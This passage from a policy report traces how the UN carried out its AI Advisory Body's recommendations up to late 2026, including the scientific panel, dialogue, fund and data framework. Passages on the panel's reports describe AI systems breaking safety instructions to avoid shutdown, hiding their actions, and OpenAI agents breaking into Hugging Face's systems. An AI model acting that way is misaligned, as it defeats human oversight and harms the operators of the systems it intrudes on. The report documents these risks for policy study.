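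The final report also drew early criticism for imprecise language. Assaad (2024), an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, complained in *The United Nations has a plan to govern AI*, an article for The Conversation, that the report is inconsistent about what AI is. Asia Times republished the article under Assaad's name, while News Arena India reprinted it as *UN's AI governance plan sparks criticism* (2024) without naming Assaad as the author.

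Assaad mainly objects to the statement that no one understands all of AI's inner workings "enough to fully control its outputs". She considers this false because engineers understand many AI systems well, and she argues that such language shifts responsibility away from the people who design them. She also criticizes the word "hallucinations", which she regards as marketing.

These objections are only partly fair. "Governing AI for Humanity" qualifies its statement with "all" and "fully", and the qualified statement is true of large language models, whose developers often cannot explain a particular output. The report hardly excuses the industry, since its next sentence complains that decision makers do not have to answer for systems they do not understand. It also puts "hallucinations" in quotation marks, as an alternative to "confabulations".

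Assaad is more convincing when she says the report lacks detail about particular applications. Safety means something different for a medical tool than for a chatbot. The members acknowledged that safety depends on context, but they did not explain how a global register of definitions would deal with this in practice.

### The capacity network

The fourth recommendation is to create a network of UN-affiliated training and research centres, ideally one or two in each region. The centres would train officials to govern AI, and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to trainers, compute and data for local projects. They would also offer online courses, fellowships and "sandboxes", which are controlled settings for testing AI systems. The UN AI Advisory Body called the idea a "distributed-CERN".

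Much of the computing power would have to come from borrowed machines. The members noted that expensive clusters sometimes sit idle and could be lent out, although engineers would first have to connect different kinds of hardware and protect urgent uses such as weather forecasting. The network could arrange loans but not require them. African users may find little to borrow nearby, since only one country on the continent has a cluster among the world's top 300.

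This was one of the least controversial recommendations. Even Kerry favoured UN work of this kind, and the OECD called the UN's expertise in capacity-building "undisputed".

An August 2024 survey also supports the case for the network. The UN technology envoy's office asked experts what makes it harder for poorer countries to benefit from AI, and about 70 rated 13 barriers from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

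| Barrier in poorer countries | Average rating | Place among the 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer technological and communications infrastructure | 4.46 | 1st |
| Less access to compute | 4.44 | 2nd |
| Less ability to train people to develop new models | 4.38 | 3rd |
| Less ability to keep trained people in the country | 4.37 | 4th |
| Less access to existing models | 3.93 | 8th |
| Lack of effective domestic policy | 3.77 | 12th |
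| Lack of international governance and standards | 3.71 | 13th |

The respondents considered international governance important, but they ranked it last. On this evidence, the network and the fund would do more for poorer countries than the dialogue or the standards exchange. But the network would do little about the greatest barrier. The members supported investment in the electricity and internet connections that AI centres need, but left it to others. Fellowships at technology companies could make the fourth barrier worse if the fellows did not return home.

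### The global fund

The fund would pay for shared computing, datasets, testing tools and a library of AI models for the SDGs, partly through the capacity network. Its board would include people from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies.

The UN AI Advisory Body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions such as computing time. It did not show how it reached this figure, but noted that it was less than 1% of estimated private-sector investment in AI in 2023.

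A footnote in the report describes a company in the global South that spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a large language model. At that price, the low estimate would buy five runs a year and the high one about 14, with nothing left for training people or collecting data.

| Sum of money | Amount | Equivalent in $70 million training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate of annual need | $350 million | 5 |
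| High estimate of annual need | $1 billion | About 14 |
| All donations to the UN's Joint SDG Fund in 2023 | $57.7 million | 0.8 |
| Private donations to the Joint SDG Fund since 2017 | $83,155 | 0.001, or about two and a half hours of one run |

This is why the members aimed the fund at small and medium-sized models, such as one that could help train farmers in their own language. Developers could also adapt existing open models with local data, which is much cheaper than training a new one.

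The fund might get better value than the company, which had rented its chips. The members remarked that owning the chips would have cost many times less. That comparison presumably spreads the purchase price over years of use, so the saving would be that large only if the fund kept its machines busy. The members proposed that developers take turns using them and pay reasonable fees towards the running costs.

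It is less clear who would pay. The members cited the Joint SDG Fund, which supports work on the development goals, as an example of existing funding. Even the low estimate is about six times what that fund's roughly 16 donors gave in 2023. Companies gave it nothing that year or in the part of 2024 covered by the members' figures.

Companies might give more to the AI fund because they could contribute computing time and models instead of cash. But such gifts are hard to value. A cloud company could count spare capacity at its full list price, and might gain customers from the gift. The members asked for independent oversight of these contributions but did not say how to value them.

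Wendy Hall, the computer scientist on the Advisory Body, compared the fund to efforts on climate change and warned that the world could repeat climate policy's mistakes by waiting, as quoted in *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*. UN officials later looked at financing options such as development bonds and debt forgiveness, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. By February 2026, Guterres (2026) was describing a fund that aimed to raise $3 billion, enough to cover three to nine years of the need the members had estimated.

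### The data framework

Developers need data as well as chips, and the UN AI Advisory Body described the market for training data as "something of a 'wild west'". Some developers take whatever data they can and hide it inside their models, while others sign exclusive deals for it. Many places hardly appear in the data. About half of the leading health datasets come from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America.

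The members wanted a UN agency, such as the Commission on International Trade Law, to start negotiations on a global framework. It would set out principles and definitions, along with common standards for recording where training data came from and how developers used it. It would also include tools such as model contracts for sharing data across borders. The framework would not have to be binding law and would create no new rights over data.

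One of the tools is the data trust. Suppose patients in several countries want researchers to train a diagnostic model on their medical records, but do not want insurers to see the records. They could have trustees control access to the records and enforce the patients' conditions. The patients would keep their legal rights and would not each have to negotiate with every developer.

The members also proposed global marketplaces for anonymised data, but it is less certain that these would protect people's rights. A supervised market with records of where data came from would be better than secret deals. But buyers can sometimes identify people in anonymised data by combining it with other sources. The framework would not prescribe how existing rights apply, so victims would have to rely on their own country's laws, which may be weak. The members said that the design must prevent commercial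 interests from undermining rights, but did not explain how.

Global Partners Digital (2024) worried more generally about how the recommendations would fit with existing human rights law and the bodies that oversee it. The data framework gives some grounds for this worry. The members named the OECD, the World Intellectual Property Organization and the World Trade Organization as supporters of the negotiations, but not the UN human rights office, which they had included in both the policy dialogue and the standards exchange.

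### The AI office

The last recommendation is to create an AI office in the UN Secretariat that would report directly to the Secretary-General. It would advise him, keep in touch with companies and civil society, and help UN agencies take a common position on AI. It would also provide staff support for the panel and the dialogue, help set up the standards exchange and the network, and assist with the fund and the data framework where necessary. The members argued that one office would cost less than separate support for each of these initiatives.

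"Governing AI for Humanity" proposes a "light and agile" AI office in the UN, with some staff on loan from other UN agencies. Yet it lists 11 possible jobs for the office's first year, including recruiting the scientific panel, designing the fund and reviewing AI policies around the world. The report gives no budget or number of staff, so it is hard to tell whether a small office could do all this.

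The office could not give orders to UN agencies or governments. Kerry accepted that it might make sense as a facilitator but did not want it to make policy. In practice, the two roles could be hard to separate, since the office would help choose the panel's members, service the dialogue and publish an annual list of investment priorities for the fund.

The other six recommendations depend on the office to different degrees. Governments could create the panel and the dialogue with modest budgets and support from existing UN staff, but the network would have little computing power to share without money from the fund.

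## What have governments done with the recommendations?

Governments have carried out two of the seven recommendations, the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, in a recognisable form. They also created a UN office for digital technology, whose work includes what the report proposed for an AI office. The remaining four became requests, a working group or voluntary efforts by existing organisations. Governments removed the global fund from their own draft before adopting the text.

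### The Global Digital Compact

UN member states adopted the *Global Digital Compact* on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out. It is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, attached to a wider declaration called the Pact for the Future. In its AI provisions, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel and start a Global Dialogue on AI governance. They also called on standards bodies to work together, encouraged partnerships on training and computing power, and asked the Secretary-General to propose options for voluntary financing.

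Governments had been negotiating all this for longer than three days. The first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) is dated 1 April 2024 and already proposed a scientific panel, an annual dialogue, a digital office in the Secretariat and a fund with a target of $100 million. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, therefore oversimplifies in calling the panel "the direct product" of an Advisory Body recommendation.

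The interim report is more likely to have influenced the April draft of the Global Digital Compact. The members suggested expert assessments every six months, and under the draft the panel would also have reported every six months. They counted "missed uses" of AI as a danger, and the draft, which Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces with a commentary, warns of "the misuse and missed use" of digital technologies. The members also briefed governments on a panel, a fund and an AI office a week before the draft appeared. This is good evidence of a connection, but Gill's office worked on both texts, so either could have influenced the other.

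Governments then changed the design. In May they renamed the dialogue an "International Contact Group on AI Governance", according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*. The United Nations' second revision, dated 26 June, restored the old name but changed who would take part. The April draft had invited experts from civil society, companies and government AI safety institutes, while the June draft brought together Member States and limited everyone else to supplying "inputs". The panel's reports became annual, and its early-warning task was dropped. When the advisory body's members proposed an annual report that September, they may have taken the idea from governments.

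### Resolution 79/325

The Compact left the details for later. The General Assembly settled them in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

| Feature | Final report's design | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's size and term | 30 to 50 experts, mandate of three to five years | 40 experts, three years |
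| Choice of experts | Nominations by governments and by experts themselves | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends 40 names and the Assembly appoints them |
| Panel's output | Annual report, quarterly digests on the SDGs, extra reports on new risks | Annual summary report, with thematic briefs when the panel sees a need |
| Dialogue's meetings | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
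| Serious AI incidents | Governments share information voluntarily | Not on the list of topics |
| Military AI | UN work to focus on civilian uses | Outside the remit of both bodies |

The panel fared better in the negotiations than the dialogue did. It kept its annual report and roughly its proposed size, and it gained stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the Advisory Body had. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and continue to do so after appointment. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, or members to recuse themselves from subjects where they have a conflict.

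Governments halved the number of meetings proposed for the Dialogue and gave it no power to make decisions. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Only the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, have a mandate to seek agreement among governments, and it is limited to "common understandings" about priorities.

The military exclusion became stricter during the negotiations. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), noted only that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. The third revision said that the resolution "does not touch" military AI. The fourth, of 17 July, extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and this wording stayed in the adopted text. The Advisory Body had also wanted the UN's AI work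 to focus on civilian uses, but its members still felt free to write about weapons, which the panel has less freedom to do.

Both bodies must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. The Assembly can decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

### The vote on the panel's members

Guterres chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. By UN regional group, 15 come from the Western group, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. The panel's regional make-up is close to the Advisory Body's, but it has two more Africans.

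On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list of appointments by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The appointments would probably have passed without a vote if the United States had not demanded one. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 Member States did not vote.

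The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The objection applies poorly to the panel, which cannot regulate anything or prescribe policy in its reports. It applies a little better to the Dialogue, because governments could one day use it to prepare rules. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday.

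Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said that the expert had close ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, which raised the possibility of a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against that expert alone.

The panel's supporters also wanted different things from it. China's representative asked the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", while the European Union stressed scientific independence. The British representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. The resolution does not address any of this.

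### How independent is the panel?

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, he argued that a scientific panel on AI needs both scientific credibility, which requires distance from governments, and political legitimacy, which requires some closeness to them. Governments help set the questions for the climate and biodiversity panels and approve their summaries. Oweke's bloc wanted a looser link for the AI panel, in which governments would give some guidance on administration and have a bigger part in nominations. Richer countries "fervently opposed" this and largely won. The panel can therefore work quickly and write what it likes, but governments can more easily ignore a report they had no part in.

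Oweke doubts that the panel can be as independent of large technology companies as governments wanted, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

Governments had also wanted to limit the UN's own influence. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Gill heads, to serve as the secretariat, and preferred to draw on several agencies. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* reports that, in the first draft of the resolution, that office was to share the work with the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The adopted text asks only for "appropriate" support from across the UN system. In practice, Gill's office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies.

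The panel's first report includes some protection against this. The people who helped edit and draft it answered to the panel on substance, and the members have promised to take no instructions from governments or anyone else. But the secretariat's influence shows in small details. The panel's disclaimer affirms the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", repeating the Advisory Body's apparent slip word for word. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

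### The preliminary report and the Geneva meeting

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. It held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online before publishing its preliminary report on 1 July. The panel's main warning, according to its *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

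The full report, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), gives several reasons for this. In one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. No scientific method can guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards goals with little supervision, will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results.

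Most countries cannot assess the most capable AI models for themselves. The panel finds that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to do so, and it estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%.

Little of this was new to specialists, since the panel's job is to summarise existing research. The report matters mainly because experts from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel accepted it as a fair account of the evidence, which makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings as another bloc's propaganda. But Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, so the two assessments are less independent than they appear.

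In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) thinks the panel went wrong at the start, with its definition of AI. He compares it with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". It dropped those words in 2023, and the EU's AI Act left them out too, although the Act still describes systems as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The panel says AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and doesn't mention objectives or designers. Salvaggio argues that this treats AI as something that came from nowhere and draws attention away from the people who build it. He connects the wording to Bengio's concern with existential risk, which he thinks gives the industry free advertising.

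Salvaggio is right about the wording, and the panel could easily have mentioned developers. The wording's effect on policy is harder to see. The AI Act doesn't mention human-defined objectives either, yet it places legal duties on the companies that provide AI. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. There is also a scientific reason not to define AI by the objectives people give it. Some of the most worrying behaviour occurs when a system pursues an objective that nobody intended.

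Five days after the report came out, governments and other participants met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. GDN Online reported that the meeting was not supposed to produce a treaty. In his opening speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres complained that companies were running an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent". He also called for international law to ban "killer robots", according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance*. The resolution excludes autonomous weapons from the Dialogue, so the delegates had no mandate to discuss such a ban.

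### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The panel released its first thematic brief, on the incident, on 21 September.

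In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long thought loss of control would require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In this case, he said, "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory". One lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel considers it more serious that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security would help with the first problem, but it might not hold against agents that understand the safeguards and plan around them.

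The panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. It does not predict a severe case, but it does not take that uncertainty as reassurance. It finds that stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control AI agents today.

This is directly relevant to the final report's three conditions for reconsidering an international agency. The first was the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain, and the brief strongly suggests that such a prospect exists. The second, systems that nobody can trace to an owner, was not met, since OpenAI identified the agents as its own within days. The announcement contains no finding on the third, signs of superintelligence. The Advisory Body did not say whether one condition would be enough, but it presented them as separate developments, any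 of which might justify an agency.

The panel did not draw that conclusion, and its mandate does not allow it to recommend policy. It did suggest that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", and it pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Governments would have to decide for themselves whether the condition was met.

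The brief is also a useful test of the panel. It appeared two months after OpenAI's disclosure, far faster than a climate report would, and it criticises industry training methods even though some panel members work for technology companies. The speed had drawbacks, because the panel released an unedited version and, as Oweke points out, thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

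### The other five recommendations

| Recommendation | What governments adopted | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Preliminary report in July, first brief in September |
| Policy dialogue | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Met in Geneva in July; New York next, in May 2027 |
| Standards exchange | A call for standards bodies to cooperate | Standards bodies run a summit and a database |
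| Capacity network | Encouragement of partnerships | Left to existing agencies and donors |
| Global fund | A request for voluntary financing options | Options published in 2025; Guterres seeking $3 billion |
| Data framework | A working group on data governance | Report due by the Assembly's 81st session, 2026–27 |
| AI office | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Operating, with a remit wider than AI |

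Of the results, the new UN office is closest to what the advisory body recommended. Governments had been planning an office for digital technology in general since April 2024, and it replaced the technology envoy's office at the start of 2025. It now does much of what the body's members wanted from an AI office, including supporting the panel.

On standards, governments only asked the standards bodies to cooperate. The bodies themselves held an international AI standards summit in Seoul in December 2025, and the International Telecommunication Union set up a public database called the "AI Standards Exchange". The database provides the register that the advisory body's members proposed, but it does not give civil society or the panel a formal part in judging the standards.

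The capacity network has no clear counterpart. In resolution 79/325 the Assembly encouraged UN agencies to offer tailored help to developing countries, within their existing mandates and budgets. Global Issues' *At UN, nations pledge people-first digital future, tighter AI safeguards* (2025) reports that Member States again encouraged partnerships for training and access to resources at a December 2025 meeting on digital development. Neither the resolution nor the meeting created the network of centres or the shared computing power that the advisory body had described.

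The commitment to the fund became weaker with each draft of the Compact. The April 2024 draft set a target of $100 million for the fund at its launch in 2025. By June the draft no longer included the target, but it still asked the Secretary-General to establish the fund. In the adopted Compact, governments asked him only for voluntary financing options that took the Advisory Body's proposal into account. The United Nations published his report on these options in July 2025. According to Digital Watch, the report aims to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This goal resembles the members' "floor under the AI divide". Guterres later set a target of $3 billion, which is 30 times the figure that governments had dropped.

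Governments also softened the data proposal. In June 2024 they were considering talks among Member States towards international arrangements for data, with common principles and standards. The Compact they adopted instead assigned the subject to a working group under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which can recommend next steps but cannot negotiate rules. The Advisory Body had suggested the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which has long experience of drafting model laws.

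### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked Member States to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "independent, credible oversight". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

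The summit's participants backed an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips, financed by governments, companies and philanthropies, to give every country a basic level of computing power. The pools would revive part of the capacity network outside the bodies the General Assembly has created.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". He also said that accountability had to extend to the companies that build these systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These proposals are close to the functions that the Advisory Body postponed in 2024 for lack of political support.

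A year is very little time, given that the interim report allowed two to more than three years for setting norms and holding states to them. The second Dialogue meets in May 2027 and can produce common understandings at most, so to meet the deadline governments would need to give it a stronger mandate or open separate negotiations. The United States, home to most of the world's AI computing power, opposes even the current arrangements. In September 2026, President Trump brought together leading technology executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so pursuing the deadline will fall to his successor.
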